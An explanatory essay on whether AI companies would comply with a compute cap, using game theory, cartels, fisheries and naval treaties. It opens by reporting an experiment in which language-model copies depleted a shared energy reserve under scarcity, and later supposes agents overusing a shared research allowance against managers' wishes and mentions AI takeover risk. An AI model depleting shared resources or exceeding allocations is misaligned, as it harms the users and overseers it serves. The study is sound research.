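A July 2026 experiment, reported in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI systems would conserve a shared resource. Four copies of a language model managed electricity for four users. Each copy could store power, reduce its demand, or add to or draw from a shared reserve. The researchers told each one to maintain its own supply for as long as the run lasted, and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce its capacity for everyone. The copies couldn't communicate or see what the others took. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in 180 runs of 24 rounds each, without telling the models how long a run would last.

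All three models preserved the reserve when it could replenish as much as they needed. When they needed 20% more than the most it could replenish, they emptied or nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs at the ordinary reasoning setting. They could have avoided this by cutting demand or contributing more. More than 93% of the resulting shortfall came in the second half of the run, so the models that overused the reserve also bore the consequences.

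Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated what four self-interested users would do at different discount factors. At 0.95 per round they preserve the reserve, and at 0.90 they deplete it. The change is complete by 0.94. The language models' average results under scarcity matched discount factors of roughly 0.90 to 0.92, although the models were never given a discount factor.

The match doesn't show that the models are impatient. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that poor planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve renews itself or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. More reasoning effort helped Google's model a lot but made no clear difference to the other two. The calculated benchmarks also assume that the rounds continue forever, whereas the runs stopped after 24.

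The experiment is weak evidence about companies under a compute cap. It had no cap, auditors or penalties, and no user could win by outdoing the others. Companies can also talk to one another and change the rules. The calculated results are more useful than the models' behaviour because they show that a small difference in discount factor can determine whether a resource survives. The experiment might be more relevant to compliance if companies let AI agents allocate their chips. An agent told to keep its own project running could use too much of a shared research allowance even if the company's managers wanted to stay within it.

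### How far ahead an AI company can look

A company's expectations about funding could matter more than its investors' patience. Suppose investors require a 15% return, the company has a 90% chance each year of getting the money it needs to stay in business, and the cap has an 80% chance of surviving. Multiplying the three gives

$$0.87 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \approx 0.63$$

The company would comply if auditors caught all cheating, but not if they caught half. The probabilities that the company and the cap will last are invented, but multiplying them is reasonable because cheating does the company no later harm if either is gone.

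A funding round can also briefly increase the gain from cheating, because a better model may raise the price investors pay for shares. If the gain doubles from 5 to 10, the return on restraint halves, and auditors would have to detect cheating twice as often to compensate. They should therefore look most closely in the months before a company raises money or sells shares to the public, as Anthropic has been planning to do. A listing might later improve compliance if shareholders could sue over false compute figures, but pressure from investors who judge the company every quarter could also weaken it.

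Expectations about automated research may shorten the horizon further. Some companies may think that once AI can do most AI research, one developer will pull so far ahead that the cap no longer matters. If such a company requires a 15% return and expects this to happen with the same probability every year, it will comply at 50% detection only if the expected wait is more than about five and a half years. If detection is certain, an expected wait of just under three years is enough. A company that expects automation within two years would cheat in both cases, at least with these payoffs. Compliance would be harder to sustain if companies expected automation on a firm date rather than an uncertain one, because cooperation could start to break down well before that date. Companies' forecasts are therefore relevant to a regulator, although a company that wants to avoid a cap or attract investors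 has reason to exaggerate how close automation is.

A fixed cap can also lose its value as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, then after three years a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow a model that once took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company that complies because it hopes the cap will slow its rivals may get that benefit for only a few years. Revising the cap regularly would extend the benefit, but companies would then have to guess how strict the next version will be.

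### Whether chips and data centres favour restraint

At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, the chips alone for a fleet of OpenAI's estimated size would cost about $53 billion. OpenAI rents much of its capacity, but whoever owns the chips still has to recover their cost. Whether this makes restraint easier depends on how long the chips stay valuable and what the cap lets their owner do with them.

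Chips that lose value quickly create pressure to use them right away. Suppose a chip's annual earnings fall by 30% a year over a five-year life. The first year then accounts for 36% of its total earnings, compared with 20% if annual earnings stayed constant, so a rule that left new chips idle for a year would be very expensive. Under a cap on research, however, the company could still use the chips to serve customers, and would lose only the difference between what the research was worth and what those customers pay. The loss could be small if customers are waiting for capacity, but large otherwise.

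A freeze on making new chips should keep existing chips valuable for longer, since old chips lose value partly because better ones replace them. Companies that already own large fleets might then profit from the cap and want it to last, but new companies would have to buy chips from them and probably wouldn't want the cap to continue.

Buildings and power connections should outlast the chips, and they're hard to move or hide. A company that needs them for another fifteen years has a lot to lose by breaching the cap if a regulator can cut off its chip supply. The same investment could also tempt it to cheat. If it borrowed on the expectation of much more capable models, and customers won't pay enough for the current ones, the debt makes obeying the cap harder each year. Costello and Kaffine leave this problem out of their model, noting that equipment an owner can't easily sell complicates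 harvest decisions.

Contracts and accounts contain some of the evidence that would settle this. Loan and lease terms would show whether a company can cover its payments from current models. Rental prices for older chips would show how fast they lose value and whether customers want the capacity that a research cap would free. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 were a natural test, because some of its training chips could have been used to serve customers instead. If the company published how it used those chips and how much revenue they brought in, outsiders could estimate what a longer period of restraint would cost.

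## Compliance when one firm can win a lasting lead

A lobster cooperative in Baja California can overfish its own waters, but it can't catch enough in one season to put every other cooperative out of business for good. An AI company might think it could beat its competitors permanently by breaching a compute cap once. If the first company to automate its research pulls so far ahead that nobody catches up, one successful breach could be worth more than all the income from complying. The studies of fisheries and forests didn't involve the chance to win a lasting lead. Whether their findings apply to a compute cap depends on how closely competition between AI companies resembles sharing a resource.

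### What AI companies share

Compute isn't a common-pool resource, because a company that buys a chip can keep everyone else from using it. The time left to make advanced AI safe and the public's tolerance of risk are better candidates.

Any company can cut short the delay a cap provides if it builds a dangerous system early, and the others can't stop it. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think that a year most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to set up something more durable.

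The value of this time depends on how companies use it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from capability research to safety gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new capability arrives. But in Gan's main example, taking the compute from customers instead cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also slows capability research. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, and the lab in the model has no rivals, but they suggest that labs can also lower the risk without slowing capability research.

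Public tolerance is a shared resource because an accident at one company can bring restrictions on all of them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn that a backlash against AI could lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Unlike lost time, tolerance can be regained if nothing goes wrong for a few years.

So AI companies do share something they could ruin. They are less well placed to protect it than Alanya's fishers, judging by the four conditions that the research on shared resources suggests for mutual monitoring:

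- **Cheap observation that identifies the cheater.** A job log names the owner of every declared job, but auditing it is expensive, and no log covers undeclared chips.
- **Few users who expect to keep dealing with one another.** Only a handful of companies train the most capable models. However, a company that expects to win outright has little reason to care what the others will think of it afterwards.
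- **Depletion that hurts everyone.** A catastrophe or a public backlash would, but losing the lead hurts only the companies that fall behind.
- **Penalties that users accept and offenders can't escape.** Companies can't fine one another, so a government would probably have to impose the penalties. An offender could also move its research to hidden chips.

### Two kinds of race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), treats the shared harm and the prize separately. In its model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country develops AGI at either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to build it receives $A$ and the other receives $B$.

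If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to $x$. When anyone has accelerated, both also suffer a harm $h$ once AGI arrives. A country whose rival keeps to the baseline therefore gains from accelerating if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > h$$

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference between first and second place. With the invented values $A = 100$, $B = 20$ and $x = 0.3$, it comes to 16. The expected payoffs then depend on the harm:

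| | Harm of 10 | Harm of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for it, 34 for the other | 46 for it, 14 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

If the harm is 10, the countries are in the same position as Ostrom's two herders. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and they end up with 50 instead of 60.

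If the harm is 30, a firm does worse by accelerating alone, so both will keep to the baseline if each trusts the other to do the same. But if one accelerates, the harm will happen anyway, and the other would rather accelerate too and get 30 than hold back and get 14. Firms that doubt each other can therefore end up in a race that neither wants. Abraham and colleagues see this as a reason for verification, which lets each firm show that it is holding back.

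If the harm were zero, racing and joint restraint would both give each side 60. One side wins the prize either way, so the two sides gain from joint restraint only because it prevents the shared harm.

The inequality also shows how an imperfect audit can help. Suppose auditors would notice a large breach but not a small one, so that a cheater can gain only a slight advantage and $x$ rises from 0.3 to 0.45. The temptation falls from 16 to 4, which is less than a harm of 10, so neither side gains by cheating if the other complies, even though the audit would miss a small breach.

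The players in the model are two identical countries with the same information. But a cap would cover more than two companies, and they differ in size and in how dangerous they think AI is. Abraham and colleagues leave unequal payoffs, differing perceptions and additional players for future work.

### Adding the prize to the compliance condition

In the basic compliance condition, a company earns $c$ a year under the cap and $r$ a year if it collapses. Cheating brings a one-time gain of $g$, and auditors detect it with probability $p$. Now suppose that a breach also has a probability $w$ of winning a lasting prize worth $W$, which ends the contest. With a discount factor of $\delta$, the company complies if

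$$\frac{\delta(1-w)\,p\,(c-r)}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; g+\delta w\left(W-\frac{c}{1-\delta}\right)$$

The left side is the expected loss if the cap collapses, which now matters only if the breach fails to win the prize. The right side is the immediate gain plus the expected value of the prize, net of the income under the cap that a winner gives up.

With the earlier values of $c = 10$, $r = 6$ and $g = 5$ and a discount factor of 0.9, income under the cap is worth 100 in total. Suppose the prize is worth 400 and the chance of winning it is 10%. If auditors detect half of all breaches, the left side is 16.2 and the right side is 32, so the company cheats. If they detect every breach, the left side rises to 32.4 and the company only just complies. Without the prize, a 14% chance of detection would be enough to make it comply.

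The chance of detection needed for compliance rises quickly with both the size of the prize and the chance of winning it:

| Chance that a breach wins | Prize worth 200 | Prize worth 400 | Prize worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 2% | 19% | 29% | 60% |
| 5% | 28% | 54% | Impossible |
| 10% | 43% | 99% | Impossible |

A lasting prize can also reverse the effect of patience. In the basic condition, companies that care more about the future are more likely to comply. But a patient company also values winning more. Suppose the prize is an income of 40 a year forever. A 10% chance of earning 40 instead of 10 has an expected value of 3 a year. If the company has a 90% chance of not winning and auditors detect a breach with probability $p$, the risk that the cap collapses costs it $0.9 \times p \times 4$, or $3.6p$, a year. When $p$ is below 83%, the expected gain exceeds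 the expected loss in every future year, and no amount of patience will make the company comply.

Nobody has measured $w$ or $W$, so the table can't predict what a real company will do. The condition also leaves out the possibility that a rival cheats and wins first. A company that expects this has less income to protect by complying, so the chance of detection must be even higher to deter it.

### Detecting a breach before it succeeds

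In the basic model, late detection still deters cheating somewhat. But once a company has won a lasting lead, the threat to end the cap does not deter it, because it no longer needs its rivals to hold back.

Suppose a secret project takes a year and then has a 35% chance of securing the lead. Auditors have a 10% chance of finding it each month and can shut it down if they do. The project stays hidden all year with probability $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, so its overall chance of securing the lead is about 10%. With a prize of 400, the company would cheat. If the monthly chance of detection were 20%, the project would stay hidden all year only 7% of the time and its chance of securing the lead would fall to about 2.4%, so the company would comply.

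The repeated version of the RAND model leads to a similar conclusion. The countries choose their pace again in every round, and if one accelerates, the other notices and both accelerate from then on. Leaving out what they earn before AGI arrives, both can hold back if

$$h > a\,(0.5-x)(A-B)$$

where $a$ is the chance that AGI arrives before the other side responds. Suppose it has a 50% chance of arriving within a year. If the rival takes a year to respond, the temptation in the earlier example is $0.5 \times 16 = 8$, just below a harm of 10. If the rival takes a month, $a$ is about 6% and the temptation is less than 1.

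A government could still punish a company that had beaten all its competitors. It could seize the company's chips, forbid it to sell the new model or make it share the technology. Companies that expect this have less to gain from cheating. No authority has comparable power over the United States or China, so early detection matters more in an agreement between them.

### Why companies might not comply

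Staff at AI companies doubt that any one company can hold back alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that signatories of the July open letter blamed "intense competitive pressure". According to 80,000 Hours, every week of restraint gives rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. A company that expects a rival's lead to last also has to worry that it will never win them back.

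Companies have changed their safety policies to account for this pressure. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could loosen its safeguards if a rival launched a high-risk model without comparable protections. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

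Anthropic's change is strong evidence against relying on promises that bind one company. It is weaker evidence against a cap that binds every company, because Anthropic's stated reason for continuing is that others might not stop, and a verified cap would let it know whether they had. Both companies also paused some training in August and September 2026, although the pauses followed incidents involving their own AI agents.

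The leading company or country may have the least interest in being monitored. War on the Rocks points out that a leader that expects a large and lasting advantage has no incentive to join a scheme that would warn its rival, although the rival may welcome one.

Even a government that is ahead may never feel safe enough to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). His view implies a very large $W$ in the compliance condition.

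### Why they might

A cap can slow every company without changing which one is ahead. If a company with two million chips and another with one million may each use 10% for research, they have 200,000 and 100,000 research chips, so the larger one keeps its two-to-one advantage. A limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run would remove much of that advantage, because both could easily reach it. The leader should therefore prefer a percentage cap, while smaller companies may prefer a per-run limit. Either is fairer to careful companies than voluntary pauses, which slow only the companies that pause. One of Fist and colleagues' criteria for AI policy is that it shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious labs.

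The prize also gives rivals a strong motive to watch one another. Suppose a competitor's breach has a 10% chance of reducing the value of a company's future income from 100 to 20. Preventing the breach is worth about 7 today, or more than eight months' income under the cap. Watching would be worthwhile even if it cost 3 and no other company contributed, whereas the herder who gave up 3 units to keep watch got back only 1.

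However, a company that catches a rival cheating might start cheating too instead of reporting it. In the RAND model, accelerating is always the best response to a rival that has already accelerated. Rivals' evidence is more likely to save the cap if an authority can stop the breach before the others feel they have to cheat too.

Fear of disaster can also deter a company from cheating. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios. In the example with 50% detection, the company's expected gain from cheating exceeds its expected loss by about 16. If the only harm it counted from a disaster were the loss of its own future income, a breach would have to raise the risk of disaster by 18 percentage points to deter it. If its managers considered disaster ten times as bad as losing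 that income, an increase of under 2 points would be enough.

Fear of advanced AI can also make a company less willing to comply with a cap. Managers who believe their own company is the most careful may conclude that the safest outcome is for their company to win. Evidence that advanced AI is dangerous should encourage compliance most when companies agree on what causes the danger and think their own systems could cause it too.

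Game theory also offers examples of restraint without complete monitoring. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states racing towards a transformative form of AI. Under a deal between them, the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops its own research. If either state breaks the deal, the race resumes.

Stafford and Trager find that the deal can hold when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, for example if transformative AI is still many discoveries away or if accidents are likely or severe. In another version, where the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the deal can still hold if the leader shares something on a fixed schedule. They also argue that large-scale cheating would probably require visible hiring and purchases.

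When the stakes are high, the deal sometimes works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the laggard has to be two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three behind, the leader would rather stop sharing.

In this bargain, the leader keeps developing AI and is certain to win, so it differs from a compute cap. It supports the narrower claim that rivals can sometimes keep an agreement they can't fully verify. Paying the laggard in money can fail where sharing technology works, because the leader moves further ahead and eventually has no reason to keep paying. This suggests that a cap may last longer if complying companies receive something they would keep needing, such as new chips, and lose access to it when they cheat.

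### How long leads last

A firm's chance of winning a lasting lead depends on how easily others catch up, and so far they have done so within months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models do about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, so competitors can get fairly recent capabilities for free. This improves the outcome for a firm that comes second and reduces the value of coming first.

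ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because US companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. It also cites an estimate that Chinese labs make up about half of their expected lag through distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. The expected lag is about 13 months, because America's top labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as China's.

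These figures allow a rough estimate of the lead a company could gain by cheating on a cap. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if the 13 months are spread evenly, each doubling of compute adds a little over three months. If an audit missed a breach of six percentage points, the error that Dean and Larsen estimate, a company under a 20% cap would have 30% more research compute than allowed, which would give it a lead of about five weeks. Under a 5% cap, the same error would give it a lead of nearly four months.

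The calculation assumes that a relationship between countries also holds for companies, and that it won't change. If both assumptions are roughly right, small breaches of a moderate cap don't put a company far ahead. The same arithmetic suggests that if only American companies cut the research share from 66% to 20%, they would lose about five and a half months of their 13-month lead. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead under limits on inputs, but probably not all of it.

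The lead among American companies is harder to measure from their announcements, but it hasn't looked permanent. In April 2026, the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find security flaws alarmed the US government. In September, OpenAI released what its supporters called a generational leap.

Automated research could make future leads last longer. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, better software could plausibly make progress accelerate even without new hardware. If a company is six months ahead at that point and its research speeds up tenfold, it will make five years' worth of progress at the old rate before its rival reaches the same stage. With the same speedup, the five-week lead would grow to nearly a year's worth.

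Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats limited compute as one of the strongest objections to this scenario, because researchers need compute to run experiments. If the objection is right, a cap on research compute would make a runaway lead less likely. That would make the cap easier to enforce than the table suggests, at least against companies that can hide only a little extra compute.

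But compliance depends on what companies believe, and past gaps of six months won't reassure a company that expects the next breakthrough to be different from earlier ones.

### Competition moves to algorithms

Companies under a compute cap would compete harder on everything the cap doesn't limit. They could hire more researchers, buy better training data or look for algorithms that get more capability from each FLOP. A cap on the share of compute used for research would also encourage them to buy more chips, since owning more chips would let them use more compute for research.

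How much algorithms can improve under a cap depends on what the cap limits. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes techniques that perform the same mathematical operations more efficiently. Researchers can check these techniques without a large training run because the results are identical, but testing them at scale takes a lot of hardware. A cap on individual training runs would barely slow this work, but a cap on all research compute might slow it.

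*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how investment in compute also speeds up algorithmic progress. It measures capability by the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and concludes that growth in this length must be proportional to growth in compute. Under OpenAI's projected compute, the model predicts that AI will complete tasks that take a person a month, at 80% reliability, seven years later than the simple trend implies. The model assumes that the runaway software progress Forethought considers plausible can't happen, so it can't show whether a cap would prevent that progress.

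If a rule delays only large training runs, better methods pile up unused, which Lifland calls a "software overhang". If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a forbidden run would achieve as much as a run nine times its size would have when the cap began. Progress could then jump if the cap ended suddenly. Raising the cap in small steps would spread out the jump, as long as no company exceeded the limit at each step.

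The overhang also makes the cap harder to enforce while it is in place. Each year a breach offers a larger jump in capability, so the chance that it wins a lasting lead may rise. With a prize of 400, a rise in that chance from 2% to 10% increases the detection rate needed for compliance from 29% to 99%. An audit that works well in the first year could be far too weak in the third, even if the auditors do their job equally well. The company with the best unused methods would be the most tempted to breach the cap, and rivals wouldn't necessarily know which company that was.

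Capping research compute should reduce the build-up but wouldn't stop it. AI Futures Project notes that people would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers.

The group also proposes limiting AI's contribution to research by restricting companies to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It projects that this would slow progress less than minimum compute shares would at lower capability levels, but more at higher ones, where a lasting lead seems most plausible. A company close to automating its research would also have the most to gain from misreporting how it uses its models.

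## How competitors have policed shared limits before

AI companies would not be the first competitors to work under a common limit. Cartels have limited their members' sales, fishing fleets have worked under catch limits, and in 1922 five governments limited the size of their navies. The arrangements differed in who did the measuring and in what happened to anyone who went over:

| Case | Limit | Measured by | Consequence of going over | Duration |
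|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lysine and citric acid producers | Each firm's sales | The firms, with checks by auditors | Buying product from firms below their quota | A few years, until 1995 |
| Fishing fleets | The fleet's total catch, or each owner's share | Governments, mostly from landings | Fines or loss of quota | Often open-ended |
| Five navies | Tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Each government for itself | None in the treaty | 1922 to 1936 |

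### Cartels that paid one another for overselling

In the early 1990s the five main producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, formed a cartel and gave each member a sales quota, from 73,500 tons a year for Ajinomoto down to 6,000 for Cheil. According to Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, each company told an Ajinomoto executive its monthly sales, and he compiled a "scorecard" for their quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less than theirs.

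The citric acid cartel worked much the same way, and auditors checked both cartels' reports. At a 1991 meeting, the citric acid producers decided that Haarmann and Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland. Production stayed very close to the plan.

Under the 1926 International Steel Agreement, a country paid $4 for every ton over its quota and received $2 for every ton under it.

Members of the lysine cartel cheated. Cheil later said it had given the others misleading figures, and Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. That was just under 5% of its 1992 quota, close to the 6% error that Dean and Larsen think a good compute audit could achieve. The cartel still largely succeeded, because the hidden tons earned Ajinomoto some extra money but couldn't drive the other four out of business. An AI company that hid the same share of its chips might hope for a lasting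 lead, in which case a much smaller audit error could matter.

Some cartels also kept each member's figures secret from the others. In a graphite cartel, the members passed round a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so everyone saw only the total. Each firm could work out its own market share without learning anyone else's. Producers of plasterboard and copper tubes sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only totals. AI companies could report research compute this way, but a total would show only whether the group had exceeded its limit, not which company was responsible.

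### Why a firm would report its own excess

A cartel member that reports high sales has to pay the others, so it has a reason to underreport. Harrington and Skrzypacz built a model to explain why members might report truthfully anyway.

In the model, a firm pays an amount $z$ for every unit it reports selling, and the other $n-1$ firms share the money equally. If the firm takes a sale from a rival, it pays $z$ and also loses the $z/(n-1)$ it would have received, which makes undercutting the others on price less attractive. To discourage underreporting, the cartel is more likely to break down when the total of all the reports is low. Let $\phi(m)$ be the chance of a breakdown when reported sales total $m$, $V - V^N$ what a firm loses if the cartel breaks down, and $\delta$ the discount factor. A firm gains nothing by hiding one unit if

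$$\delta\,[\phi(m-1)-\phi(m)]\,(V-V^N) \ge z$$

In an example with four firms, a discount factor of 0.9 and a payment of 2 per unit, total sales average 90 units and never exceed 100. If each unit short of 100 adds 0.56 percentage points to the chance of a breakdown, the cartel is worth 400 to each firm under the model's formulas. Hiding a unit then saves 2 and costs 0.0056 × 0.9 × 400, also about 2.

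Even when everyone is honest, sales fall 10 units short of the maximum on average, so this cartel has a 5.6% chance of breaking down in each period. The threat is worth making only if unexpectedly low demand is rare. In the simplest version of the model, average demand has to be more than $(n-1)/n$ of the maximum, which is 75% for four firms and 90% for ten.

Lying is much easier to deter if everyone knows what the total should be, because a false report makes the reports add up to the wrong number. The others can't tell who lied, but they can punish the whole group. A regulator could make a similar check using chip makers' sales records, although those are less exact than the model requires.

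This helps with hidden chips but not with mislabelled research, because a company that reports an experiment as customer service still reports the correct total of chip-hours. A hidden sale of lysine also takes a customer from another producer, while a hidden experiment takes nothing that rivals would notice. Harrington and Skrzypacz point out that a firm can prove it made a sale by showing an invoice, but can't prove that it didn't make one. An AI company has the same trouble proving that it didn't train a model.

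*Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) shows that in a class of similar models, punishments that fall equally on all firms can't sustain any collusion, while payments from firms above their quota to firms below it can. Companies under a compute cap could adopt such payments instead of threatening to abandon the cap, which would hurt the honest companies too. Payments work best for small breaches, because a charge per chip-hour won't deter a company that expects to win the whole market.

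### Deciding what counts as cheating

American sugar refiners ran an association called the Sugar Institute from the late 1920s until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936. This case is a looser comparison because the refiners had no cap. According to Genesove and Mullin's *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, the institute enforced a code of business practice that made secret price cuts easier to detect, but it never fixed prices, production quotas or market shares.

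*Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) draws on detailed notes of sugar refiners' weekly meetings. The refiners used the meetings to interpret and adapt their rules, to decide whether someone had cheated, and to explain unusual actions before the others mistook them for cheating. Some refiners cheated, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent.

A compute cap would raise many similar questions, such as whether a project that makes a model both safer and more useful counts as capabilities research. Companies would have fewer disputes if they could ask before starting a project. A neutral body would probably have to answer, since rivals shouldn't see one another's research plans. Genesove and Mullin also note that a trade association has less power to audit its members than a company's head office has to audit its divisions.

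### Why cartels end

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of cartel duration and found an average of about five years. Many cartels collapse within a year, while others last five to ten years and a few last decades. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown.

Cartels more often end because outsiders enter the market or members disagree over how to adjust the deal than because members cheat. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average. Nearly 80% ended through antitrust enforcement, and only six broke up mainly because of cheating, although many others had tolerated some cheating for years.

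These figures probably overstate how well cartels police themselves. The authorities may never hear of a cartel that collapses after three months. Some of the enforcement cases also began when a cartel stopped being profitable and a member confessed in return for leniency, so a cartel recorded as ended by the authorities may already have been failing economically.

About a third of the 81 cartels had a scheme for compensating members whose sales differed from the plan, and those cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. This fits Ostrom's observation that lasting arrangements tend to start with small sanctions. It doesn't prove that retaliation destroys cartels, since members may retaliate only when the deal is already failing.

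Levenstein and Suslow also found that a member close to bankruptcy endangers a cartel, but changes in market interest rates have no apparent effect. So a regulator should perhaps worry more about one AI company running out of money than about a general rise in the cost of capital.

The vitamin cartels show how outsiders can undermine a shared limit. By the early 1990s, 21 chemical manufacturers had joined the cartels, which eventually covered 16 products. Most lasted until 1999. But China's share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and by 1994 the B6 cartel's members had concluded that their agreement was no longer viable. If the leading American companies capped their research, a developer outside the cap could likewise benefit from their restraint without breaking any promise. But it would still need chips, and governments control the supply of chips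 far more tightly than anyone controlled the ingredients of vitamin B6.

Cartels are an encouraging precedent for monitoring because they kept track of their members without courts or inspectors, and while hiding from the police. A legal compute cap could use both courts and inspectors, and could operate openly. Cartels are a poor precedent for motivation, however, because a cartel's limit raises its members' profits almost immediately. A compute cap would probably cost companies money at first, and much of the benefit would go to the public.

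### The race to fish

In fisheries, by contrast, a government usually sets and enforces the limit. Regulators have often capped the catch of a whole fleet and closed the season once the boats reached the total. That protects the fish if the total is right, but it gives every owner a reason to fish quickly before the season closes.

Suppose ten boats share a limit of 1,000 tonnes and catch 100 tonnes each. One owner buys a bigger engine for the price of 20 tonnes of fish and catches 140 tonnes before the season closes. The others now catch about 96 tonnes each. If they all buy bigger engines, each boat is back to 100 tonnes, and each owner has spent the value of 20 tonnes for no gain.

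By the early 1990s, boats racing each other to catch fish had cut Alaska's halibut season to a few days a year. Limiting the equipment doesn't necessarily help. Alaska restricts salmon boats in Bristol Bay to 32 feet in length, so owners built wider ones.

An individual quota, or catch share, gives each owner a fixed share of the total allowed catch. An owner with a right to 100 tonnes gains nothing by racing other boats to catch them. Alaska introduced individual quotas for halibut in 1995, and the season grew to about eight months.

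Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, tested whether this happens more generally by comparing 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar fisheries that didn't, before and after the change. They found strong evidence that catch shares lengthen the season. Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, studied 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, 121 of which had catch shares by the end. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below 10% of its recorded maximum. By 2003, the proportion of collapsed fisheries was about half as high among those with catch shares as among those without.

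The evidence about racing is more convincing than the evidence about collapse. Governments didn't choose fisheries for catch shares at random. Well-run fisheries may have been more likely to get them, although Costello and colleagues tried to correct for this. Also, a small catch doesn't always mean a small stock.

Catch shares still need enforcement. Officials can weigh fish at the dock, because owners have to land their catch to sell it, but a crew may throw small or damaged fish overboard to save its quota for more valuable ones. A company's research compute has no equivalent checkpoint. The closest is the release of a model, but by then the company may have used the model internally for months.

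An industry-wide limit on research compute would probably start the same sort of race, with each company buying chips to use up the allowance before its competitors could. A fixed allowance for each company would avoid this race. A 10% cap falls in between, since it rewards buying chips much as a fleet-wide limit rewards buying engines.

A fixed allowance would end the competition for compute, but AI companies would still race to get results from it first. A fisher can catch the quota in March or October and earn roughly the same, whereas an AI company may earn far more from a model if it finishes before its competitors. Making allowances tradable, as many catch shares are, could make this worse by letting the richest company buy up its rivals' research capacity.

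### Battleships under the Washington Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a naval treaty in Washington to stop a race in building battleships. It set these limits, in tons:

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
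| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The five countries also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. Because navies weighed their ships in different ways, the treaty defined a common measure called standard displacement, which included the crew and ammunition but left out fuel. Counting chips in H100-equivalents serves the same purpose.

Each government measured its own ships and told the others the size and building dates of new ones. The treaty provided for no inspections or penalties. This mattered little for battleships, because they took years to build and foreign naval officers could watch the construction.

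Smaller excesses were easier to hide. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each, but Italy built several that were well over. In 1936 one of them, the *Gorizia*, had to stop at Gibraltar for repairs, and British officials realised how heavy it was. The treaty gave them no remedy and was due to expire within months anyway.

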